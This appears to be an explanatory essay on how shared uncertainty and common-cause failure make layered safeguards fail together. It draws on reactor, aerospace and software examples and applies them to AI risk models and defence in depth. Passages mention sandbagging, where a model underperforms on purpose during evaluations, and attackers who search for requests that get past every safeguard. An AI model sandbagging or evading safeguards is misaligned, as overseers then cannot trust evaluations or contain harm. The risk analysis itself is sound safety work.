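The effect grows quickly as uncertainty about the failure rate increases. Suppose the analyst's distribution for the rate is lognormal, with a 95th percentile three times the median. The correct probability that both valves fail is then about 1.6 times the square of the average rate. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, it is about 7 times the square. With three valves, the correct probability that all of them fail is about 360 times the cube of the average rate.

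### Three safeguards

Now suppose that an AI system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9, and that harm occurs only if an attacker gets past three safeguards. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 if capability is low and 0.5 if it is high. The average failure probability of each is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.059³ ≈ 0.0002. The correct answer multiplies within each capability level first:

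0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0125

This is about 61 times more, although every individual failure rate was right. The chain rule shows why. The first safeguard fails with probability 0.059. If it does, the capability is probably high (the chance rises from 10 to 85 per cent), so the second safeguard fails with probability 0.425 instead of 0.059. If the second also fails, high capability is almost certain and the third fails with probability 0.498. Multiplying 0.059 × 0.425 × 0.498 gives 0.0125 again.

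| Number of safeguards | Product of the averages | Correct probability that all fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0251 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | 61 |
| 4 | 0.000012 | 0.0063 | 516 |

The shortcut therefore makes extra safeguards look much more valuable than they are. A fourth safeguard would only halve the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case where capability is high, and in that case each safeguard stops only half of the attempts. The product of the averages wrongly implies that the risk would fall by a factor of 17. The developer might gain more from finding out whether capability is high. If better tests lowered the estimated chance of high capability from 10 to 1 per cent, the estimated risk with three safeguards would fall from 0.0125 to about 0.00125.

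### Three scenarios

The same kind of shared uncertainty has a different effect on a list of scenarios when any one of them is enough to cause harm. If the chance of high capability is still 0.1, and each of three scenarios has a yearly probability of 0.001 under low capability and 0.2 under high capability, then each has an average yearly probability of 0.0209.

| Scenarios that occur in the year | Assuming independence | Correct |
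|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 94.85% |
| One | 6.01% | 4.11% |
| Two | 0.13% | 0.96% |
| Three | 0.001% | 0.08% |

Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one scenario in this case, giving 6.1 per cent instead of the correct 5.1 per cent. But it badly understates the chance of two or more, giving 0.13 per cent instead of 1.04 per cent. The expected number of scenarios is 0.0627 either way, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. Shared capability concentrates the same expected number of scenarios in fewer years, with more scenarios in each of them.

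Bunching raises the expected loss if harms compound. Suppose a single scenario costs $1 billion, but two or more in the same year overwhelm the people who respond to them and cost $20 billion in total. The expected loss is then about $250 million a year, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give about $86 million. If each scenario cost $1 billion however many others occurred, the two calculations would agree.

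The direction of the error depends on what the analyst is calculating. Where capability pushes all the probabilities the same way, assuming independence understates the chance that every safeguard fails and overstates the chance that at least one scenario occurs, but does not change the expected number of scenarios that occur. No single assumption about dependence is therefore cautious in every case. Assuming that two pumps always fail together is pessimistic when either one is enough to cool the reactor, but optimistic when the reactor needs both. In the second case, it gives a 0.6 chance of inadequate cooling in strong shaking, whereas independent failures would give 0.84.

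When expected losses are added up, dependence between the scenarios affects the spread of the total but not its expected value. Suppose a developer has nine scenarios, each with an expected loss of $100 million and a standard deviation of $100 million. The expected total is $900 million whether or not the scenarios are independent. If they are independent, their uncertainties partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of $300 million. If the losses all depend on the same unknown capability and move together, the standard deviation is $900 million. A reader who saw only the $300 million figure would then think very large losses much less likely than they are.

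The earthquake comparison breaks down when attempts are repeated. The strength of ground shaking varies largely by chance from year to year, whereas a given AI model has one capability level, which the analyst doesn't know. Suppose ten attackers try to get past the three safeguards above, and their results are independent once capability is known. Treating every attempt as a separate 0.0125 chance gives an 11.8 per cent chance of at least one success. The correct figure is 7.4 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that capability is low, in which case practically every attempt fails. If all ten attempts fail, the chance that capability is high drops from 10 to about 3 per cent. Ten years without an earthquake would hardly change an estimate based on centuries of records.

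### Benchmarks as a measure of capability

Some AI risk models already make capability an explicit variable. Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI use a six-step method: choose scenarios, break them into parameters, estimate each parameter for the case without AI, choose indicators of capability, estimate how AI changes each parameter, and combine the results. The indicators are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete a step using an AI that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They aim for about five difficulty levels per parameter, so each expert in effect supplies about five points on the curve pᵢ(c).

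Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured capability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Each step in an attack has a probability conditional on the benchmark score and on success in the previous step. If the steps run in order, the chain rule allows these probabilities to be multiplied, because an attacker who has completed one step has also completed those before it. Murray and colleagues rightly multiply them at a given score, and they note that conditioning on the score helps to capture correlations between the steps.

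They left f(c) open. Their network can take a probability distribution over benchmark scores, but they report results for two fixed settings, the best scores of autumn 2025 and an AI that solves every task. At the 2025 scores, estimated risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. These results are conditional on capability, so a safety case for a model of uncertain capability would still have to weight them by f(c). It would also need a joint distribution for the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Sampling the two scores independently would produce many simulated AI systems that are very good at one kind of hacking and very bad at the other, and part of the correlation would be lost again.

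The numbers are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and in some comparisons the humans estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than the models did.

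Disagreement between experts is one kind of shared uncertainty that the method does handle well. In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and uses all of that person's parameters. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each a probability of 0.3 while another gives each 0.7. Averaging the experts step by step gives 0.5 for each step and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 for the attack. Keeping each expert's answers together gives (0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.085, nearly three times as much. The covariance identity applies here too, with the choice of expert in place of capability. Sampling this way preserves the difference between a generally optimistic expert and a generally pessimistic one, but separate ranges for each step don't record whether a single expert is torn between thinking that all the steps are easy and thinking that all are hard.

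Murray and colleagues also acknowledge some independence assumptions. They do not measure the covariance between an attack's probability of success and the number of attackers, although an attack that works well should attract more of them. Suppose a given benchmark score is equally likely to mean 10 attacks a year that each succeed with probability 0.1, or 40 that each succeed with probability 0.4. Multiplying the averages gives 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 successful attacks a year, but the correct expectation is (1 + 16) / 2 = 8.5. Because the two uncertain quantities are multiplied, ignoring their dependence makes even the expected number wrong. Jackson and colleagues observe that simpler cyber risk models often make similar assumptions, treating their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

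In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same approach to convert companies' differing capability thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They state that the model ignores correlation between the stages of an attack and does not adjust the stage probabilities for the attacker's skill. A skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every stage, so averaging over attackers before multiplying has the same effect as averaging over capability.

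Anterola and colleagues also use a single multiplier to account for how a developer releases a model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and can be higher if anyone can download the model. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it would fail if open release increased harm by a larger factor for more capable models. Suppose a model with low capability would cause $1 billion of harm under public access, and open release would multiply that by 1.5. A model with high capability would cause $20 billion, and open release would multiply that by 5. If the chance of high capability is 0.1, multiplying the average multiplier by the average harm gives 1.85 × $2.9 billion, or about $5.4 billion, but the correct expected harm is $11.35 billion.

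A benchmark score is only evidence about capability. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues assume that the evaluations are accurate. They expect that explicitly modeling possible errors in the evaluations would introduce a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all their risk models, which would outweigh any other parameter. In the three-safeguard example, the 0.1 could be the chance that a model which scored low is in fact highly capable. Conditioning on the score alone would then give a risk of one in a million, when the true figure is 0.0125.

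### Forecasts of biological risk

The most direct estimates of how risk varies with capability concern biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

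An individual's answers of this kind have to fit together. If q is the probability that AI reaches the threshold and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be negative, someone who gives these two figures cannot put q above 20 per cent. Group medians need not obey the equation, because different people may supply each median, but the low baseline is consistent with most forecasters' view that AI would not reach the threshold until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A risk assessment that still used the unconditional 0.3 per cent after that would be giving weight to the possibility that AI had not reached the threshold, when it already had.

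Several of the thirteen capabilities in the study raised the experts' median forecast by a similar amount. Adding these increases would count some of the same effect more than once. Experts who hear that AI can match top virologists on one test will infer that it is good at other biological tasks too, so each conditional forecast already includes part of the effect of the other capabilities. Experts would have to be asked separately about the risk if AI had two of the capabilities.

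The estimated value of safeguards also depends on what the AI can do. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with two measures in place: developers keep their models closed and protected against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. This is a reduction of about two thirds at one capability level, and applying it at every other level would mean assuming that the measures work equally well at all of them.

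*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, drew on an experiment that measured capability in the laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three were completed by 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet and 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant, and only four or five people in each group succeeded. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete all three.

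Judged by a written test, AI had passed a threshold that experts in the 2025 forecasts associated with a fivefold increase in risk, but models from about the same period gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. An analyst who used the test to measure c would therefore estimate a very different risk from one who used the experiment. Neither measure shows what newer models can do, or how much they would help someone who already has laboratory training.

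Parry and colleagues also asked 65 of the forecasters to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, given different possible results from a repeat of the experiment with newer models. (Their definition also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion.) The median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices using AI succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. These estimates resemble a fragility curve, with the novices' success rate in place of the strength of shaking.

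Because the curve is almost straight, the risk at the average success rate is close to the average risk. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three results. The average risk is 0.62 per cent, and the curve gives 0.6 per cent at the average success rate of 20 per cent. For a single risk with a nearly straight curve, a best guess about capability is therefore enough. To find the chance that this outbreak and a major cyberattack both happen, the analyst would need the whole distribution of capability, and a curve showing how the risk of the cyberattack varies with the same measure of capability.

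### Cutting capability into bands

Few analysts treat c as continuous. The formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the probabilities of capability, misuse and harm, treats capability as either present or absent. This is a correct application of the chain rule, but it counts capability as "present" both in a model that barely has it and in one that far exceeds human experts.

Suppose that, if the capability exists, it is equally likely to be weak or strong. People misuse a weak model with probability 0.1, and that misuse causes harm with probability 0.01. For a strong model, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. The average probability of misuse is 0.3. An expert who pictures a typical capable model might put the probability of harm given misuse at 0.105, halfway between 0.01 and 0.2, which gives a product of 0.0315. But most misuse involves strong models, so the probability of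 harm given misuse is 0.168, and the correct product is 0.0505. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the expert allows for which models people misuse.

When several scenarios require the same capability, their joint probability must include the probability of that capability only once. If the capability exists with probability 0.1 and two scenarios each follow with probability 0.2 when it does, each scenario has a total probability of 0.02. If the scenarios are independent once the capability exists, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. Multiplying the two totals wrongly gives 0.0004 because it counts the 0.1 twice.

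Using more capability bands helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each of three safeguards fails with probability c³, so failures are rare at low capability and rise steeply near the top. An analyst divides the scale into equal bands, finds each safeguard's exact average failure probability within each band, and multiplies the three averages.

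| Number of bands | Estimated chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.089 |
| Continuous scale | 0.100 |

Using two bands misses almost half of the risk, and using five misses about a tenth. The missing risk comes from covariance within the bands, since even inside the top band the safeguards are all weakest at the same time. Checking the safeguards one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because every row gives the correct average failure probability of 0.25 for a single safeguard.

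Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by interpolating between their levels to get a continuous curve. This works well if risk rises smoothly, but in the cyber models, the language models standing in for experts often described narrow bottlenecks, with offensive ability rising sharply once an AI gets past them. Suppose each of an attack's three steps has a success probability of 0.1 at one level and 0.5 at the next, and a new model falls midway. Interpolation gives 0.3 for each step and 0.027 for the attack. If instead a single bottleneck affects all three steps, and the model is equally likely to be on either side of it, the attack succeeds with probability (0.1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.063.

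The top band has no upper limit. Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, a much stronger successor would get the same score, which is why Murray and colleagues select benchmarks that current models have not yet mastered. An estimate for "solves every task" may be based on a model that only just does so. For stronger models, that estimate will be too low wherever the failure curves are still rising.

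## Common-cause failure in reactors, aircraft and software

Even if an analyst knew an AI system's capability exactly, two of its safeguards might fail together because they share some other weakness. Reactor engineers use the term common-cause failure when two or more components fail within a short time from a shared cause. For example, a maintenance crew that puts the wrong oil in two pumps can disable both.

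Common-cause failure differs from one failure triggering another. If one pump seizes and the second burns out from carrying the whole load, an analyst can show this in an event tree by giving the second pump a higher failure probability on the branch where the first has failed. Common-cause failure also differs from the shared uncertain rate described earlier, because an analyst who knew exactly how often each pump fails would still have to allow for the wrong oil.

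*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts an event as common-cause only if the components belong to the same system at the same plant and fail or degrade close enough in time to endanger the system's task. They must also share a cause that could have affected the other components in their group, and failed equipment outside the components must not have disabled them.

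To help prevent double counting, the IAEA reserves common-cause models for dependencies that the event trees and fault trees don't already include. Suppose two valves run on compressed air from one tank, and the fault tree includes "tank empty" as an event. If the analyst also applies a common-cause factor estimated from records that include empty tanks, the total includes the risk of an empty tank twice. Since 2015, American common-cause estimates have left out events that the plant models represent explicitly.

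### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that its twin shares. Take two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, with 10 per cent of failures shared. Shared failures then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and each pump fails on its own with probability 0.0009. Both pumps fail if a shared failure occurs or if each happens to fail on its own:

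P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

The chance that both pumps fail is one in 10,000. Squaring each pump's failure probability of 0.001, which assumes the failures are independent, gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 100. Once one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 if the failures were independent.

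Shared causes also limit how much improvements reduce risk. If engineers halve each pump's failure rate, the chance of losing both pumps falls to a quarter if failures are independent, but only to about half in the beta-factor model. Adding a third identical pump would cut the risk a thousandfold under independence, but it barely reduces the risk in the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause disables every pump in the group. That assumption is too pessimistic, because some shared causes disable only two of three pumps.

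American analysts therefore mostly use a more detailed version with "alpha factors". As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define it, the alpha factor for k components in a group of m is

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of the m components.

### Estimates from plant records

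The failure counts come from component records that US plants submit to an industry institute and from event reports operators file with the NRC. Counting takes judgment because two pumps may fail weeks apart, one may have run badly without failing, or the shared cause may be doubtful. In such cases, analysts divide one event among several outcomes. In a group of three components, for example, an event might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

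Motor-driven pumps that failed to start illustrate the calculation. For 2006 to 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt found about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events. Rescaled to pairs of pumps, these come to 144.9 single failures and 1.35 double ones. The analysts combine them with a starting estimate based on all kinds of components, which has the weight of 22.4 single failures and 0.47 double ones:

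α₂ = (1.35 + 0.47) / (144.9 + 22.4 + 1.35 + 0.47) ≈ 0.0108

About 1.1 per cent of failures are therefore shared, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.6 per cent. Ma and Kvarfordt use the same figure as the beta factor for a pair of components. Other equipment has much higher beta factors. The last column below applies each beta factor to a pair of components that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

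| Failure, in a group of two | Shared fraction | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0% | 1 in a million |
| Motor-driven pumps of all kinds fail to start | 1.1% | 12 in a million |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps fail to start | 3.7% | 37 in a million |
| Service-water strainers clog in extreme conditions | 8.5% | 86 in a million |
| Cooling-water intake screens clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 154 in a million |

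Even at 1.1 per cent, shared failures make up more than nine tenths of the risk of losing both pumps. The result also depends on which records the analyst uses. The factor for auxiliary feedwater pumps, a kind of motor-driven pump that supplies backup cooling, is more than three times the average for all motor-driven pumps.

The shared fraction also depends on the cause of failure. When Ma and colleagues sorted the pump failures by cause, the fraction was about 3.5 per cent for environmental causes such as heat or debris. An engineer who knows that debris stopped one pump should therefore consider a failure of the second more likely than the average factor suggests.

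Common-cause events have become rare. Ma and colleagues count 164 in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The starting estimate for a pair fell from 4 per cent in the 1991–2005 data to 2 per cent in the 1997–2015 data. The decline in events is good for safety, but it leaves less evidence for the next estimate, and Ma and colleagues expect to need new methods.

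Some of the numbers rest on very little data, as one correction shows. The first version of the 2020 figures gave a factor of 0.6 per cent for steam-turbine-driven feedwater pumps that fail to start. The analysts then found that they had included reactors with only one such pump, where no shared failure is possible. Only five reactors had two or more, and their records contained no failures to start, shared or independent. The estimate rose to 2.1 per cent, which is the starting estimate for all components.

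### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was written without access to any of these records and relied instead on "bounding techniques". Where it was not known how closely two failures were linked, the study calculated the joint probability under independence and under complete dependence and took the geometric mean of the two. For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the bounds are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, and the mean is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A beta factor of about 3 per cent, which is reasonable by today's data, would give the same answer. But the formula takes no account of how the pumps are linked, so it gives the same result whether they are side by side or in separate buildings.

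In response to strong criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed fault trees and event trees as a method but judged the study's treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. They could not say whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because weak treatment of common causes tended to lower the estimate, while cautious inputs and a failure to credit operators' ability to improvise tended to raise it. They were certain, however, that the study's stated uncertainty was much too small.

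Their most useful criticism is that the study's team allowed for common causes only in event trees it had already selected for other reasons. Suppose an analyst drops every sequence with a probability below one in ten million. A sequence that needs three failures, each with probability 0.001, has a probability of one in a billion if they are independent, so the analyst drops it. But if a common cause accounts for 1 per cent of each component's failures and disables all three, the true probability is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the cut-off. The analyst would miss this error because the sequence is no longer in the model when they add the common causes.

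Common causes also remove the warning that partial failures give. Lewis and colleagues imagined an accident that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a hundred. In 10,000 trials, each event would happen about 100 times, but the chance of the accident would be only about 1 per cent, so engineers could learn much from the partial failures. If a fire caused all three events at once, there would be no earlier partial failures to learn from.

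In response, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, the part that most people had read. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, broadly agreed with the Lewis group in its own reviews of the study, except about accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should and about how cautious the study's numbers were. On the second point, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 but was probably too pessimistic. This claim is about the central estimate and does not settle the Lewis group's main complaint, about the width of the error bands.

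### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of the study was published, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues call it the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor of its type up to then. The fire disabled several systems that were supposed to back each other up. Builders had violated the rules for keeping cables apart, which are meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a safety system and its backup.

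Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours, and the operators could no longer keep the pressure down. The only pump still adding water was meant for another purpose and was too small for the long term. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

In its analysis of the fire, the Reactor Safety Study treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event. It assumed an exponential distribution with an average of five and a half hours, which gives a 63 per cent chance of failure within that time. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that all four valves ran on compressed air from one tank, which emptied because the operators had used the valves so often. The study's method would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles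 on the next.

A reader of the study would not have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents. Lewis and colleagues listed eight kinds of event that can disable many systems at once, including fires, floods, earthquakes, sabotage and human error. They thought the best protection was to guard against these events directly, because no one could convincingly settle how completely the trees covered common causes.

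### Aircraft and the loss of Ariane 5

Aircraft engineers mostly look for common causes by inspecting the design. ARP4761, SAE International's recommended practice for aerospace safety assessment, last revised in December 2023, sets out three analyses for this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and ask what could disable everything in each one, such as a burst fluid line or a loss of cooling air. In a particular risks analysis, they start from an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst engine turbine, and trace what it could hit. In a common mode analysis, which always covers software, they check redundant parts for a shared flaw, such as a faulty resistor in every flight control computer.

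The results include requirements to keep certain systems apart. If the manufacturer meets them, the analyst has better grounds for multiplying failure probabilities in the fault tree. Browns Ferry had separation requirements too, so the reliability of the multiplication depends on how well inspectors check what was built.

The maiden flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows why software belongs in the common mode analysis. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), states that the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. It carried an active inertial reference system, which tracks a vehicle's motion and orientation, and a backup. Both ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. They had left one variable, related to horizontal velocity, unprotected against excessive values. The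 variable stayed within range on Ariane 4's trajectory but exceeded it on Ariane 5's. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to BTW Media's account of the findings.

For this fault, beta was effectively 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit has a 0.001 chance of a random hardware failure on a flight, and that the software has a 0.001 chance of meeting a value it cannot handle. One unit alone would have about a 0.002 chance of failing. Adding an identical backup cuts the hardware risk to one in a million but leaves the software risk at 0.001, so it only halves the total. An analyst who assumed the units failed independently and squared 0.002 would get four in a million, which is 250 times too low.

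In the conclusion quoted in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. It added that the pre-flight reviews and tests had not adequately covered the inertial reference system.

### NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Three decades later, a NASA study called *Shuttle Risk Progression* re-estimated the risk of the early flights using what the agency had learned since. According to collectSPACE, it put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the loss of Challenger in January 1986.

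Those figures may be somewhat high, because they imply that the shuttle had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. But at 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000.

Dependence explains part of the difference. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe how NASA compiled its Critical Items List, the register of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA worked upward from individual components and concentrated on single, independent failures, which can easily miss two parts failing together. The booster joint that failed on Challenger had two rubber seals, one backing up the other, and cold weather had stiffened both.

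Omitted causes probably explain more. The model behind the retrospective figures was built after the loss of Columbia in 2003, so it includes ways of losing a shuttle that NASA took seriously only after the two accidents. By July 2005 NASA's working estimate was about 1 in 100, and the actual record was two losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57 (The New York Times, 2005). Chance could explain that gap, because at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, two or more losses in 113 flights would happen about 31 per cent of the time.

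### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy works well against hardware that wears out, because two copies rarely wear out at the same time. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, as it was in Ariane 5's two inertial reference units. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

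In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

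Voting still helped. A calculation from the published counts shows that a randomly chosen set of three programs would give a wrong majority on about 37 inputs in a million, a 19-fold improvement over a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore understate the failure rate of the three-program system by a factor of more than 30.

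Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, arguing among other things that the programmers had not followed the disciplined development process the method requires, so the results might not apply to serious projects. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and had not tried to settle whether the method was useful. Their defence is sound, because one experiment with one problem can show that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. But an engineer can't use it to estimate how strong the dependence will be in an aircraft's control software.

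In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant joined Knight and Leveson to examine the programmers' mistakes. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. Such overlapping failures are harder to prevent, because keeping the teams apart or giving them different tools might not help.

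Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are hard for every programmer. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two separately written versions fail independently on any given x, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². The average of this over all inputs exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. This is the covariance identity again, with the difficulty of the input in place of capability. Unless every input is equally hard, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each version fails on 7 per cent of the hard inputs, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on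 700 inputs per million. If failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail together on about 0.5 inputs per million, but they actually do so on 49 per million.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and joint failures can be rarer than if the teams failed independently. Deliberately using different methods is therefore more promising than only keeping the teams separate, though an engineer would still need evidence that the hard inputs differ between teams.

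Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the level of reliability aircraft need, experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently. To confirm that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to observe the pair for about a billion hours, which is as long as it would take to test the complete system directly. A thousand test rigs would need more than a century to do this.

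### Applying the methods to AI safeguards

The reasoning behind these methods applies to AI safeguards as well as to pumps. An analyst can ask what two safeguards share, include a separate term for shared failures in the calculation, and add the common causes before discarding any scenarios. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies especially well because many AI safeguards are programs that must handle the same input.

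A beta factor of 1 or 10 per cent taken from nuclear data would be a guess if applied to AI safeguards. A pump's beta factor is based on hundreds of recorded failures of similar machines over 15 years, and where there are few records, analysts can use an estimate for reactor components in general. Most AI safeguards have no comparable failure record, and developers may replace a safeguard before such a record exists.

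Reactor engineers have not solved this problem for their own software either. Ma and colleagues report that their laboratory is still exploring whether operating records can yield common-cause factors for digital control systems. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to such systems by considering features specific to software. The adapted method can make the analyst's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't supply the missing failure data.

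*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with N-version programming, in which many programs are written to the same specification. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the versions written by 27 people did, and counting them as independent would be even less justified.

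Joint failures are easier to measure in AI safeguards than in reactors, where engineers may wait years for a pump to fail. Testers can send the same requests to two safeguards and count how often both fail. If 300,000 randomly chosen requests produce no joint failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the joint failure rate is below one in 100,000, without assuming that the two safeguards fail independently.

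The result holds only for the mix of requests in the test. Unlike wrong oil or intake debris in a plant, attackers deliberately look for requests that get past every safeguard. In the example with one hard input in 100, both safeguards fail on 49 requests per million. If attackers learn which inputs are hard and make them half of all requests, the rate rises to 2,450 per million, although neither safeguard has changed.

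## Failure conditions shared by AI safeguards

AI developers have no safeguard they can fully rely on, so they use several and expect some to hold when others fail. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it in their published safety plans. Its value depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers of safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten layers fail together 10 per cent of the time, so the last nine add no protection.

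### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend, to see where real safeguards might lie between these extremes. Three adjust a model's behaviour through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor.

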